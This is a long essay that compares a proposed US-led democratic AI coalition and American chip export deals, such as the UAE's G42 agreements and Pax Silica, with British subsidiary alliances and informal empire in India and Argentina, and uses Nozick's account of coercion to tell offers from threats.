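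Simpson reports a proposal by the legal scholar Isobel Roele to distinguish states by their incorrigibility instead of their illiberality, which would tie coercion more closely to conduct. Roele thinks Russia and China would be more likely to acquiesce on those terms. Simpson agrees, and adds that the interventions in Serbia, Iraq and Libya were motivated less by the lack of democracy there than by impatience with governments that kept ignoring Security Council resolutions. This is a generous account of the Iraq war, since the Council never authorised the invasion. Roele's idea still suits AI quite well. If a state agreed to a rule on dangerous models and repeatedly broke it, others would have a reason to act against it, whether or not it was a democracy.

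### How democracies have behaved abroad

An advocate might give up the claim to authority and say only that democracies are likely to treat foreigners better. Regime type would then be evidence about future conduct, and the prediction can be tested against the historical record.

The imperial record is discouraging, because widening the electorate did not stop the British Empire from growing. Britain occupied Egypt in 1882, gave most men the vote through the Reform Act of 1884, and annexed Upper Burma in 1886. In 1918 Parliament extended the vote to nearly all men and most women over 30, and the empire reached its greatest extent shortly afterwards, when Britain took over former German and Ottoman territories. The new voters did not necessarily want this expansion.

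France was more democratic but no more restrained in its conquests. The Third Republic, founded in 1870, elected its parliament by universal male suffrage, and it took Tunisia, most of Indochina, Madagascar and much of West Africa. Jules Ferry, who as a minister had made French primary schools free, compulsory and secular, told the Chamber of Deputies in July 1885 that superior races had a duty to civilise inferior ones. Georges Clemenceau answered that he had been wary of such talk ever since German scholars claimed to prove that France had to lose the war of 1870 because the French were an inferior race. The free parliament allowed Clemenceau's criticism, but the conquests continued.

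The legal scholar Bill Bowring, whom Simpson discusses, does not think the liberal empires were milder than the others. He says that people in Soviet Central Asia lived in much better material conditions than people in British India. He has a point about schools and clinics in the later Soviet decades, but a famine brought on by Soviet policy killed well over a million people in Kazakhstan in the early 1930s, so the comparison depends heavily on the years chosen. Bengal had a famine on a similar or larger scale in 1943, under a government that answered to London. Neither case suggests that voters in the ruling country protected the people outside it.

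The best evidence for the advocates is the democratic peace, the finding that established democracies have rarely or never fought wars against one another. Michael Doyle helped make it famous in 1983. Scholars disagree about the reasons. Elected leaders may find it harder to win support for a war, or democracies may trust one another's promises, and some sceptics think a shared fear of the Soviet Union explains much of the record after 1945. Even so, the pattern has held up well, and it gives countries inside a coalition of democracies a good reason to expect peace with each other.

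The peace among democracies is much less reassuring for everyone else. Democracies have often fought non-democracies, and Doyle himself warned that the principles that keep liberal states at peace with one another can make them reckless towards other states. The standard statistics cover wars between recognised states, so they exclude covert operations and most colonial conquests. The United States helped to overthrow elected governments in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, and worked to undermine Chile's before the coup of 1973. Rawls, who relied on the democratic peace, listed all three interventions as failures of supposedly constitutional democracies. All three countries were much weaker than the United States, and most states would be in the same position if one side gained a large lead in AI.

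Regime type also predicts conduct better in some areas than in others. Simpson reports the legal scholar José Alvarez's observation that many governments that violate human rights keep their trade agreements. A repressive state might likewise report AI accidents promptly, and a free one might hide them to protect a company. Simpson also cites Reus-Smit's earlier complaint that liberals' proposals for the world often rest only on observed trends. Even if democracies did behave better on average, that would be a reason to trust them with more, but it would not make them anyone's representative.

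### American standing

Regime type is a warrant that a country can lose, and the United States has started to test this. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, asks thousands of experts detailed questions about how each country is governed. It adjusts statistically for how harshly each expert grades, then sorts countries into four groups. Closed autocracies, such as China, do not hold meaningful national elections. Electoral autocracies hold national elections but do not let the opposition compete fairly. Electoral democracies hold free elections, and liberal democracies also have courts and legislatures that restrain the government.

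In its report of March 2026, V-Dem moved the United States from liberal to electoral democracy, the first time in more than 50 years that the country had fallen out of the top group. Checks on the president weakened most, while elections held up better. These ratings are expert judgments, which a shared mood can influence. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng have argued that more objective measures, such as how often incumbents lose, showed little of the worldwide decline that expert ratings had recorded in earlier years. But a slow drift in mood is a poor explanation for a sudden fall in one country. Weaker checks on the president are a particular problem for a plan that would give the American executive powerful AI. Amodei himself says that safeguards are eroding in some democracies, though he doesn't name them.

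The downgrade still leaves the United States far more democratic than China, but it raises the question of what determines which country leads the coalition. If it were the quality of a country's democracy, the leader would be a country like Denmark, which is at or near the top of V-Dem's index and whose territory of Greenland the United States has threatened to take. Denmark is not a candidate, because it has no frontier AI company and no large army. The United States would lead because of its power, and democracy is a qualification it happens to have. Britain in Mill's day was also powerful first, and then concluded that the qualities it had were the ones that entitled a nation to govern others.

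Defenders can fairly answer that only two countries could lead, and that the electoral democracy is much the better of the two. But this argument rests on a comparison, and it would hold equally well if the United States were merely less dangerous than China.

### What would settle it

Whether democracy is a different warrant depends on what happens when the powerful state fails the test. Nobody could demote Britain on Lugard's scale of civilization, because Britain did the ranking. Europeans later built a better system, a human rights court that could rule against a powerful member. Ireland, which Britain had ruled until 1922, brought a case in 1971 against the British government over the interrogation of detainees in Northern Ireland. Britain had helped found the system and was by far the stronger country, but in 1978 the European Court of Human Rights found that it had subjected the men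 to inhuman and degrading treatment.

Amodei's coalition has no equivalent yet. Its founders could create one by letting a body that the US government does not control judge every member's use of AI, and by writing down what a member loses if it fails, including access to shared chips. They would also have to admit a monarchy that passed and suspend a useful ally that failed. A hard case would arise if an American president used AI to track political opponents and a court with Kenyan and Brazilian judges ruled against him. The other members would then have to decide whether to stop sending the United States the Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips on which its lead depends.

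## Whether conditional benefits make allies or dependents

In October 1800 the East India Company assured the Nizam of Hyderabad, who ruled a large state in southern India, that it had "no manner of concern" with his subjects or servants. In the same treaty he ceded much of his territory to the Company and agreed to consult it before negotiating with any other power. Amodei also promises members of his coalition full authority over their own affairs, but they would have to meet the coalition's standards to share its chips. The Nizam and his heirs kept their own courts, taxes and army for another 148 years, but they found it harder and harder to refuse what the British asked.

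### The treaties with Hyderabad

A subsidiary alliance was a treaty under which an Indian ruler paid for British military protection and gave up an independent foreign policy. Lord Wellesley made his first major one as governor-general with Hyderabad in September 1798, according to Telangana360's *Hyderabad Treaty of Subsidiary Alliance* (2026). The Nizam, Hyderabad's ruler, had good reason to want protection, because the Marathas, a confederacy that dominated western and central India, had defeated him in 1795 while the East India Company did not intervene. He then enlarged a corps of Indian infantry under French officers, which had about 14,000 men by 1798. Wellesley was worried about France and wanted Company troops to replace the corps.

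Under the treaty of 1798 the Company supplied 6,000 sepoys (Indian soldiers in its service) with artillery, and the Nizam paid 2,417,100 rupees a year for them in quarterly instalments. If he fell behind, the Company could deduct the money from a tribute it owed him, and if he still paid late, he had to assign it the revenue of whole districts. He agreed to dismiss his French officers, never to employ another Frenchman, and to admit no other European without the Company's consent. The troops would protect him and his heirs and put down rebellions, but they would not collect his taxes. The Nizam hesitated to dismiss the French officers, and that October Company troops surrounded their camp. The French-led corps gave up its arms without a battle.

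In 1799 the Company and the Nizam defeated Tipu Sultan of Mysore and divided much of his land. Their treaty of October 1800 then raised the force stationed in Hyderabad "in perpetuity" to 8,000 infantry and 1,000 cavalry. Instead of paying for these troops in cash, the Nizam ceded nearly everything he had won from Mysore in 1792 and 1799, along with some older possessions. This land nominally brought in about 6.3 million rupees a year, more than two and a half times the subsidy of 1798. Both sides acknowledged that much of it yielded far less, and the Company agreed to bear any shortfall and keep any surplus. Since the Nizam had won most of the ceded land with British help, he ended up with roughly as much territory as before the wars, but the Company now had a permanent army in his country and the land to pay for it.

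The Nizam also gave up most of his foreign policy. He promised to attack nobody, to accept whatever settlement the Company reached in his disputes with other states, and to consult it before opening any negotiation. In 1798 both sides had promised not to deal separately with the Maratha government on important matters, but in 1800 only the Nizam took on the wider duty to consult. According to Telangana360, an official named Mahipat Ram lost his post after trying to improve relations with the Maratha princes, which the British thought incompatible with the alliance.

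Other rulers could join the alliance. In the treaty's public articles, the Company and the Nizam said they would readily admit the Peshwa, the head of the Maratha confederacy. But in a secret article they required him to accept the Company's arbitration of his claims against the Nizam and to pay permanently for Company troops. He refused until December 1802, after a rival Maratha chief had driven him from his capital.

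In January 1804 the Company and a new Nizam added another article to the treaty of 1800. It opened each side's territory and forts to the other's troops in any joint war, and obliged officials on both sides to give those troops all the help they could.

### What became of the protected states

Awadh, a rich kingdom on the Ganges plain, lost far more than Hyderabad did. Wellesley pressed its ruler, Saadat Ali Khan, to disband most of his own army and pay for more Company troops. Saadat Ali proposed to abdicate in favour of his son, but refused when Wellesley wanted him to hand power to the Company instead. When Saadat Ali protested that he could not afford such a large British force, Wellesley concluded that the Company should take land to cover the cost. In November 1801 Saadat Ali ceded more than half of his territory. The Company annexed the rest in 1856, on the grounds that his successors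 had governed it badly.

John Stuart Mill defended the annexation of Awadh in an 1859 essay. He argued that because British troops had protected Awadh's kings from their own subjects, Britain was responsible for how those kings ruled and should have removed them sooner. He was right that Britain was responsible. But if British protection had helped cause the misrule, Britain annexed Awadh for a problem it had partly created.

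Thomas Munro, a Company soldier and administrator, had seen the danger four decades earlier. He had spent seven years governing land the Nizam ceded in 1800, and in August 1817 he wrote to the governor-general, Lord Hastings, about the harm subsidiary forces did. Indians had usually got rid of a bad ruler through a palace coup, a rebellion or a foreign conquest, and the British force prevented all three. A ruler who relied on foreigners for his safety became lazy, and then cruel and greedy, because he no longer had to fear his subjects' hatred. Munro expected the system to "destroy every government which it undertakes to protect".

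Hyderabad's later history only partly supports Munro's view. Its rulers ran up debts for the Hyderabad Contingent, another force with British officers, and in 1853 the Nizam assigned the cotton-growing province of Berar and other districts to the British to pay for it. A settlement of 1902 reaffirmed his successor's sovereignty over Berar but left the British administering it in return for a fixed annual payment. But Hyderabad outlasted British rule in India by a year, until the Indian army took it in September 1948. Salar Jung, its chief minister from 1853 to 1883, repaired its finances and reorganised its administration, which suggests that protection did not always ruin a government. Telangana360 also warns against blaming the alliance alone for the state's rural poverty. Munro was right that protection removed a ruler's main reason to govern well, but some protected governments had other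 reasons.

No ruler could simply leave. The treaty of 1800 had no end date and no procedure for withdrawal, and in 1803 the Company promised a new Nizam that it would observe the treaties "until the end of time". The Peshwa tried to leave by force in November 1817, three months after Munro's letter. The Company defeated him, abolished his office and took most of his land.

### G42 and the American chip agreements

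The United Arab Emirates has gone further than most countries in changing its technology policy to get American AI. G42, an Abu Dhabi company whose chairman is the country's national security adviser, used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. American officials objected. In late 2023 G42's chief executive said the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both the United States and China. In early 2024 its investment fund said it had sold its Chinese holdings, and that April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation* relays a Wall Street Journal report about Jonny Gannon, a former CIA operative who investigated G42's links with China and later helped Abu Dhabi meet Washington's security demands.

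The Nizam also had to dismiss his French officers, but unlike the servers and shares that G42 gave up, the soldiers he lost could have defended him.

In May 2025 the two governments agreed on a much larger exchange. The UAE would get American chips for a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and it promised to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own. In July 2026 the US Commerce Department loosened its controls further, on terms published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). UAE government agencies, G42 and the related company Core42 can now buy advanced AI chips without a licence. The agencies can also buy some military and space equipment. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) lists Amazon, Apple and xAI among the American companies in the UAE that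 get the same access to chips. Other Emirati companies still need a licence.

The department's published reasons for the change include the UAE's help against Iran, its trade with the United States and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment there. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access to AI chips* presents the change as a reward for that help, which is the kind an ally gives.

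The same rule also requires G42 and Core42 to "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply for approval again. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* explains that their present approval expires automatically on that date unless the department gives notice. By September, G42 was in early talks about taking on an American company as majority shareholder or setting up a new entity in the United States, but it had made no final decision, according to Eastmoney's *阿布扎比G42据悉考虑引入美国控股股东 以确保获得先进AI芯片* (2026).

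This would be a much bigger concession than removing Huawei. A foreign majority shareholder could decide what G42 builds and whom it serves. The UAE government would keep its own access to chips, but companies it owns do not automatically share that access.

Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, reports that the Emirati company Core42 sees the country's new export status as good for AI security. Some critics think Washington gave away too much. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, reports their fear that China could rent computing power from G42, which is building the largest data centre outside the United States. The UAE can bargain because it has money, energy and a location that matters to American strategy against Iran. Most of the countries that a democratic coalition might recruit have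 no comparable advantages, so they would probably get worse terms.

### Country tiers and certified regulation

The UAE negotiated for itself, but the Biden administration had tried to set terms for every country at once. In January 2025, in its last days, it issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 partners could buy advanced chips almost without limit. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none. Every other country could import about 50,000 advanced chips between 2025 and 2027, not counting small orders and sales to specially approved companies. A country in this tier could double its limit by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export controls.

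The tiers did not follow regime type. The middle one included India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland as well as Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, and the European Commission objected. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before most of it was due to take effect, arguing among other things that giving dozens of countries second-tier status would damage relations with them. Nvidia had also campaigned against the rule, so the withdrawal cannot be credited to the middle-tier countries alone. But the episode shows how fragile such terms are. One administration set them without a treaty, the next withdrew them, and the affected countries had no vote on either decision.

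A few months earlier, a Cambridge researcher had proposed a more formal scheme in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). Its Secure Chips Agreement was modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would set safety standards for the largest AI training runs and check whether each country's regulation met them. Members could not sell large quantities of the most advanced chips to a country whose regulation did not meet the standards. A country that later complied could ask them to reconsider. The scheme would need the active cooperation of only a few chip-producing places, such as the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

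The controls would be narrow, covering fewer than one in 400,000 chips. They would be hard to evade by stockpiling, because AI chips become outdated within a few years or even months. Belfield admits that critics could call the scheme an unfair hierarchy, as they have called the nuclear treaty, and that the UAE and Saudi Arabia might resent it. He also points out that his agreement would give China a way to regain access to the chips, whereas the present controls simply cut it off.

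Under his proposal, a country could see what it had to do and get a decision from an agency instead of the US Commerce Department, which is an important improvement on the diffusion rule. That improvement depends on who controls the agency, though, and he thinks its members would more likely be American allies, without China. A later stage of the plan is also worrying because chips might have to carry hardware that reports their location and allows remote enforcement. A government that fell out with the suppliers might then lose the use of chips it had already bought.

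### The terms compared

| | Hyderabad, 1800 | UAE, July 2026 | Secure Chips Agreement | Democratic AI coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the weaker party gets | 9,000 Company troops and a guarantee against attack | Licence-free chips for its government and two companies | The most advanced chips | Chips, chip-making equipment and joint AI defences |
| What it gives up | Land, independent diplomacy and the right to start a war | Chinese suppliers, and perhaps control of G42 | The freedom to leave frontier AI unregulated | AI-powered repression, and chip sales to adversaries |
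| Who decides disputes | The Company | The US Commerce Department | An international agency | Not stated |
| What leaving costs | War with the Company | Licence-free access to chips | New chips, and possibly the use of old ones | Chips and joint defence |

The biggest difference between the two arrangements is the penalty for leaving. The Peshwa lost his throne, whereas no one proposes to depose the Emir of Abu Dhabi for buying from Huawei. If the UAE went back to Chinese suppliers, it would lose money and time, perhaps several years of progress, because Huawei makes so few AI chips compared with Nvidia. That would be a serious loss, but a rich state could survive it.

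The AI proposals also require less of members, and some of the requirements protect other people. Regulating dangerous training runs reduces a risk to everyone, and giving up AI-powered repression benefits a member's own citizens. The Nizam's promise to attack nobody similarly gave others some protection, but his promise to let the Company settle his disputes mainly increased the Company's power.

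Joint defence resembles the subsidiary alliance more than any other part of Amodei's plan, including the trade in chips. In practice, most of the drones, cyberdefences and computing power for secret military work would come from the United States. A small member that stopped developing its own defences would then depend on systems that foreigners could switch off, as the Nizam depended on troops who took orders from Calcutta.

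Munro's warning applies here too. A monarch with foreign AI defences, and AI surveillance at home, would have little to fear from his subjects. Amodei's ban on AI-powered repression directly addresses that danger, if someone enforces it. The American rule of July 2026 has no such safeguard. The reasons published for it concern Iran, trade, investment and preventing smuggling. The rule also makes it easier for the UAE government to buy some goods that Washington controls because police forces can misuse them.

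### Offers and threats

The philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 paper "Coercion" suggests a way to tell an offer from a threat. The test compares what will happen to someone who refuses a proposal with what would normally have happened if nobody had made it. If refusing leaves the person worse off than they would have been without the proposal, it is a threat. A robber who demands £50 and says he will otherwise break the victim's arm is therefore making a threat. A shopkeeper who proposes to sell a coat for £50 is making an offer, because a customer who refuses still has the £50.

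It is hard to decide what counts as the normal course of events. In one of Nozick's examples, an owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat compared with how the slave has a right to be treated. In another example, a dealer who regularly sells drugs to an addict announces that he will now sell them only if the addict beats someone up. The addict has no right to the drugs, but he is worse off than usual if he refuses. Nozick counts both as threats, and suggests that when the usual course of events differs from the morally required one, the right comparison is whichever the recipient would prefer.

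For a coalition, the question is whether a country that declined to join would be worse off than if the coalition had never existed. At present, buyers in most countries, such as a university in Brazil or Kenya, can order Nvidia's AI chips without a US licence. The US has a worldwide licence requirement, but according to the Federal Register the Commerce Department enforces it only for certain groups of countries and for companies with headquarters or parent companies in some of those countries. The coalition would be making an offer if it left that trade alone and gave its members joint drug approval, shared research and help against cyberattacks. It would be threatening Brazil and Kenya if it stopped selling them chips until they joined.

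Amodei wants to make it "less and less attractive" to stay outside the coalition. That could happen because members do better, just as a growing telephone network makes it less convenient not to have a telephone. But his essay doesn't make clear whether the coalition would deny chips to neutral countries as well as to adversaries. If it did, neutral countries would be worse off than they are now, so the proposal to them would be a threat.

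A government can also make a threat look like an offer by splitting it into two steps. The diffusion rule would have capped chip imports for countries that had faced no cap before, then let them double their allowance by accepting American security standards. The larger allowance looked generous only because of the new cap. Belfield comes close to acknowledging this when he writes that states would have an incentive to join his scheme "whether they initially agreed with it or not".

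The hardest cases are those in which the normal course of events changes. In 1798 the Company's proposal to the Nizam was mostly an offer. If he had refused, he would have been as exposed to the Marathas as before, but he would have kept his French-trained corps. By 1800 the corps no longer existed, and refusing the Company's terms would have been far more dangerous. Accepting the first offer had weakened his position for the next. The same may be true of G42. In 2023 it could have kept its Huawei equipment and done without Microsoft. It has since rebuilt its business around American chips and cloud computing, so refusing American ownership now could be much more damaging. A government can sign a series of agreements that each pass Nozick's test at the time and still end up unable to refuse the next one.

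A threat is not necessarily wrong. States threaten polluters with fines, and most people approve. A coalition that withheld chips from a country until it stopped unsafe work on engineered viruses would be threatening it for a good reason, since the country should have stopped anyway. The same threat would be much harder to defend if the coalition wanted the country to sell a national company or drop a cheaper supplier.

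### Replies from defenders

Defenders can answer that alliances always carry conditions. A country that joins the European Union must adopt its entire body of law, which candidates did not write, yet few people call Estonia a colony. This is a good reply to anyone who objects to conditions as such. But Estonia could vote on new EU laws as soon as it joined in 2004, and the EU treaty lets members leave, as Britain did. The Nizam's treaty with the Company gave him no such vote or right to leave. The Company could increase its demands after he signed, and the treaty gave him no way to seek easier terms.

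Another reply is that nobody is owed advanced chips. American, Dutch and Taiwanese companies spent decades and enormous sums developing them, and their governments may block sales. That is true, and it justifies refusing to sell to a hostile army. But the addict in Nozick's example was not owed drugs either, and the dealer was still threatening him. A supplier that cuts off a regular customer to change its behaviour is using its power over that customer, even if it has the right to stop selling. The reply works better for benefits that the coalition itself would create, since outsiders would not have received those anyway.

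Defenders can also say that members would keep their own armies and laws, but the Nizam kept his too. In 1800 his forces were large enough for him to promise 6,000 infantry and 9,000 cavalry for any joint war. Sovereign states today are far better protected than he was, both by the UN Charter and by the difficulty of occupying a modern country. But Amodei cannot rely much on members' armies, because he thinks a country three years behind in AI might be almost defenceless against the leader. If he is right, an army without the coalition's AI would be nearly useless, so members that kept their armies would still depend on whoever supplied the AI.

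### Refusing a later demand

A member is an ally if it can refuse a new demand and keep what it has already been promised. A coalition's founders could protect this ability in its treaty by fixing the entry conditions in advance and letting members vote on any change. A member that left could keep buying chips for a notice period of several years, long enough to find or build an alternative, and no supplier could disable chips it had already sold. Members could also buy from more than one country unless security required otherwise. Neutral states could keep buying on today's terms, so that both joining and staying out would be tolerable.

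The American government would lose some of its leverage under such a treaty, and a strong supporter of the coalition might think that loss too great. A member could use the notice period to build up its stocks and then turn to China. A shorter notice period for countries caught smuggling chips or attacking other members would reduce that risk.

G42's deadline will provide some evidence before anyone negotiates a treaty. If the company finds an American majority owner by 6 April 2027, outsiders will struggle to tell whether it sold willingly, since it already has American investors and might get a good price. The evidence would be clearer if G42 stayed in Emirati hands and applied again. The Commerce Department has promised to judge applications case by case, on American security and foreign-policy interests and on the applicant's record of compliance. If the department approved an Emirati-owned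 G42 that had kept its promises about China, the UAE would have refused a demand and kept its chips. If the department rejected the application, the UAE would have to choose between keeping its most important AI company in Emirati hands and getting it Nvidia's newest chips.

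## Whether control without rule counts as empire

Amodei describes the coalition he proposed in June 2026 as "coordination among sovereign states". It would not govern anyone, collect taxes abroad or appoint viceroys, so it would not be an empire if empire means rule. But nineteenth-century Britain got much of what it wanted from countries it never ruled, and historians have argued since 1953 about whether those countries belonged to its empire.

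### The imperialism of free trade

Before *The Imperialism of Free Trade* (Gallagher and Robinson, 1953), most historians measured the British Empire by its colonies. Mid-Victorian politicians believed in free trade and complained about the cost of colonies, so the standard account was that Britain lost interest in empire in the 1840s and regained it around 1880. Gallagher and Robinson compared measuring the empire by its colonies to judging icebergs by the parts above the water.

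They pointed out that Britain kept annexing territory in the supposed age of indifference, including New Zealand, Natal, the Punjab and Hong Kong between 1841 and 1851. But the colonies had received at most a sixth of the nearly £1.2 billion in credit that Britons had built up abroad by 1880, and they never bought much more than a third of British exports.

Gallagher and Robinson argue that British governments mainly wanted trade to be safe and had little reason to interfere where a local government could guarantee this. When a local government could not, and was weak enough to be pressured, they used treaties, loans or warships, and annexed its territory only if those methods failed. Britain extended its control "informally if possible and formally if necessary". A map of the colonies therefore leaves out the places Britain controlled without annexing them.

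The most common method was a treaty of free trade and friendship. In 1807 the British navy carried the Portuguese royal family to Brazil, out of Napoleon's reach. Three years later the British envoy obtained a treaty that set a lower tariff in Brazil on British goods than on Portuguese ones, and one clause made the terms perpetual.

One weakness of Gallagher and Robinson's theory is that both British intervention and its absence can count as evidence of control. When Britain did not intervene, they often explain that local people who lived off the trade were already protecting it. That may be true, but a better test is what happened when the weaker country wanted something that British interests opposed.

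### Loans, railways and beef in Argentina

In 1824 George Canning, the British foreign secretary, wrote that Spanish America was free, and "if we do not mismanage our affairs sadly she is English". That year London investors lent the province of Buenos Aires £1 million, and in 1825 Britain signed a commercial treaty with the new state.

The loan gave Britain very little control. Buenos Aires stopped paying interest within four years, and the bondholders waited until 1857 for a lasting settlement. Warships achieved little more. Juan Manuel de Rosas, who dominated the country from 1835, kept foreign ships off its rivers, and in 1845 Britain and France blockaded Buenos Aires and forced a passage up the Paraná. The campaign failed, and in 1849 Britain accepted that navigation of the river was Argentina's affair. Rosas fell in 1852 to a rival governor, whose province wanted to trade directly with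 Europe. Gallagher and Robinson concede that the attraction of British trade did more to remove Rosas than the British government did.

Railways changed the relationship from the 1860s, when the Argentine government began guaranteeing some British companies a 7 per cent return. British firms came to own most of the network, which let landowners on the pampas sell wheat and meat to Europe. In the 1880s the country doubled its exports and increased its foreign debt sevenfold. Because the landowners dominated Argentine politics and wanted foreign credit, British diplomats seldom had to demand anything.

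Creditors gained more power over Argentina once it needed new loans. In 1890 it could not pay its debts, and Barings, the London bank most exposed to them, nearly collapsed. A committee of London bankers arranged a new loan in 1891 to cover the interest. In return Argentina pledged its customs revenue and promised to withdraw paper money from circulation, so foreign creditors were setting part of its monetary policy. But Argentina could not keep to the plan, and in 1893 the creditors accepted lower interest for several years. Some investors wanted the British government to intervene, but the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, publicly declined.

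A country could extract the largest concessions by controlling access to its market. In 1932 Britain promised to favour meat from its own dominions. Argentina sold nearly all its chilled beef in Britain and had nowhere else to send it, because the United States barred fresh Argentine meat. Under a 1933 treaty, Argentina kept most of its British sales. In exchange, it cut tariffs on British goods, let British coal in duty-free, reserved the sterling it earned for payments to Britain and promised "benevolent treatment" to British companies. Julio Roca, the vice-president who signed the treaty, said in London that Argentina was economically an integral part of the United Kingdom.

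Even then, Britain's control over Argentina had limits. Argentina had stayed neutral throughout the First World War, and in 1948 Juan Perón's government bought the country's British-owned railways.

### Platt's objection

The historian D. C. M. Platt argued in articles of 1968 and 1973 that Gallagher and Robinson had mistaken the hopes of merchants and a few ministers for British policy. He found in the official correspondence that British governments wanted their traders to compete on the same terms as other foreigners and usually refused to collect private debts. He added that most Latin Americans before about 1860 were too poor and too self-sufficient to buy much from Britain, so British influence was both weaker and less deliberate than the theory requires.

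Platt is persuasive about the years before 1860, and Salisbury's refusal in 1891 also fits his account. Platt's point about intentions matters less, because Doyle's definition of empire doesn't include motive and a country can acquire effective control without planning to. The 1933 treaty is harder to reconcile with Platt's account, but it falls outside the period he wrote about.

A. G. Hopkins defended a version of the concept of informal empire in 1994. He distinguished the power to make a government do a particular thing from the power to set the conditions in which it chooses. Britain seldom gave Argentina orders, but London largely set the standards for creditworthiness, and Argentine governments tried to meet them. The distinction is useful, but the second kind of power covers a great many cases. London's lenders also influenced the United States, which still put up tariffs against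 British goods and industrialised behind them.

Attard, in *Informal Empire*, thinks the central issue was always whether historians would accept a new concept of empire, which explains why more research on Argentina has not ended the argument. It is clearer that Britain could not dictate to Argentina in 1849 but had much more success in 1891 and 1933, when Argentina urgently needed a lender or a buyer and had no good substitute. A country's dependence on an AI supplier would likewise matter most when it urgently needed AI and had no good alternative.

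### What the United States offers and asks

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Through it, groups of American companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications, and the government helps with finance and diplomacy. According to the Atlantic Council, members of Pax Silica, Washington's coalition on AI supply chains, will get a "concierge" service to help them buy American products, but foreign companies appear ineligible to join the groups that sell them.

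The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025. Prokerala's *AI security* (2026) reports that it had 24 members by late June 2026. They include Japan, South Korea, Australia, Israel, Britain, India, Sweden and the Philippines. The European Commission announced in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) that it had signed for the EU. The members also include the monarchies of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, as well as Singapore and Kazakhstan, two countries where no opposition party has taken power through an election since independence.

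Japan's foreign ministry published the founding declaration with its *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). The signatories say they will "endeavor to provide" trusted partners with access to the full range of AI technology, cooperate in protecting sensitive technologies and reduce "excessive dependencies". The declaration requires so little that a member could hardly break it. It sets no deadlines or penalties, gives nobody a vote and has no procedure for leaving.

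Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, calls Pax Silica a "construction strategy" rather than a containment strategy in the Washington Examiner's *America’s AI race against China gets a boost* (2026). When India signed, he rejected "weaponised dependency", a phrase in the headline of Lokmat Times' report on the ceremony. But in August his department drafted the letter telling countries to choose between the American and Chinese initiatives. Stanciuc reports that the letter described signing the declaration as "a commitment" and not merely a "membership subscription". The obligation in the letter is much heavier than anything in the declaration.

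Anthropic wants the government to keep promoting American AI abroad, because "locking in trusted American infrastructure now" would deny China footholds in other countries. In the company's better scenario for 2028, the world economy runs on American AI and Chinese firms have few customers beyond a handful of autocracies. Although the policy is aimed at China, anything that makes it harder for Kenya to switch to a Chinese supplier also makes it harder to refuse an American one.

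*Winning the Innovation Race*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that widespread adoption will let the United States define technical standards and that buyers will keep their "digital sovereignty". Both can be true if the standards are open and buyers can switch suppliers, but not if only American products meet the standards.

### American law at New Clark City

The closest parallel so far to the old informal empire is a US request in the Philippines. Pax Silica's first industrial hub would occupy 1,600 hectares at New Clark City, north of Manila. Manila Bulletin's *US wants American law to govern new Philippine AI hub* (2026) reports that Washington asked for the site to have embassy-like status, with American common law and a form of diplomatic immunity. Helberg said that investors needed protection that would outlast changes of government in both countries.

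Britain and other powers had similar privileges in China from the 1840s, with their citizens answering to their own consuls instead of Chinese courts. China agreed to this after losing a war, but the Philippines refused. The head of the agency that manages the land said the hub would operate under an ordinary business contract, with "no special arrangement" for the US government. By August, according to the Pacific Forum, the two sides had agreed to do without immunity or American jurisdiction, and Helberg had complained that reports of the request took it out of context.

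Filipinos can compare this with what happened when their country became independent of the United States in 1946. Congress made free trade and the larger payments for war damage depend on a constitutional amendment giving Americans the same rights as Filipinos to exploit the country's natural resources. The Philippines, much of it in ruins, amended its constitution the next year. In 2026 it was in a far stronger position and could say no, but many Filipinos still object to the hub. According to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026), tens of thousands were protesting against it in November.

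### How a supplier could apply pressure

Governments have used licences more than any other means. American export law covers many chips made abroad with American technology, so Washington can block a sale by a Taiwanese factory. It has blocked such sales to China and Russia, and it used the prospect of chips to get the UAE's G42 to drop its Chinese suppliers.

In June 2026 the government applied export controls to models as well. Anthropic shut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on a Friday night, days after releasing them. Masnick (2026) traces the decision to a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that Amazon had reported to the government, but a Washington Examiner headline ties the limits to suspected Chinese access. The government had lifted the controls by mid-July, after Anthropic added safeguards (Zimmermann, 2026, *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders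 in the field*). Washington was not trying to change any ally's policy, and Americans lost the models too. Still, users abroad who had begun to rely on Fable 5 learned that a decision in Washington could end their access overnight.

Five days after the shutdown, Amodei told G7 leaders at a private lunch that countries should cooperate on "structured access" to frontier models and on a chip trade that excludes China, according to a source cited in PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that no binding agreement followed.

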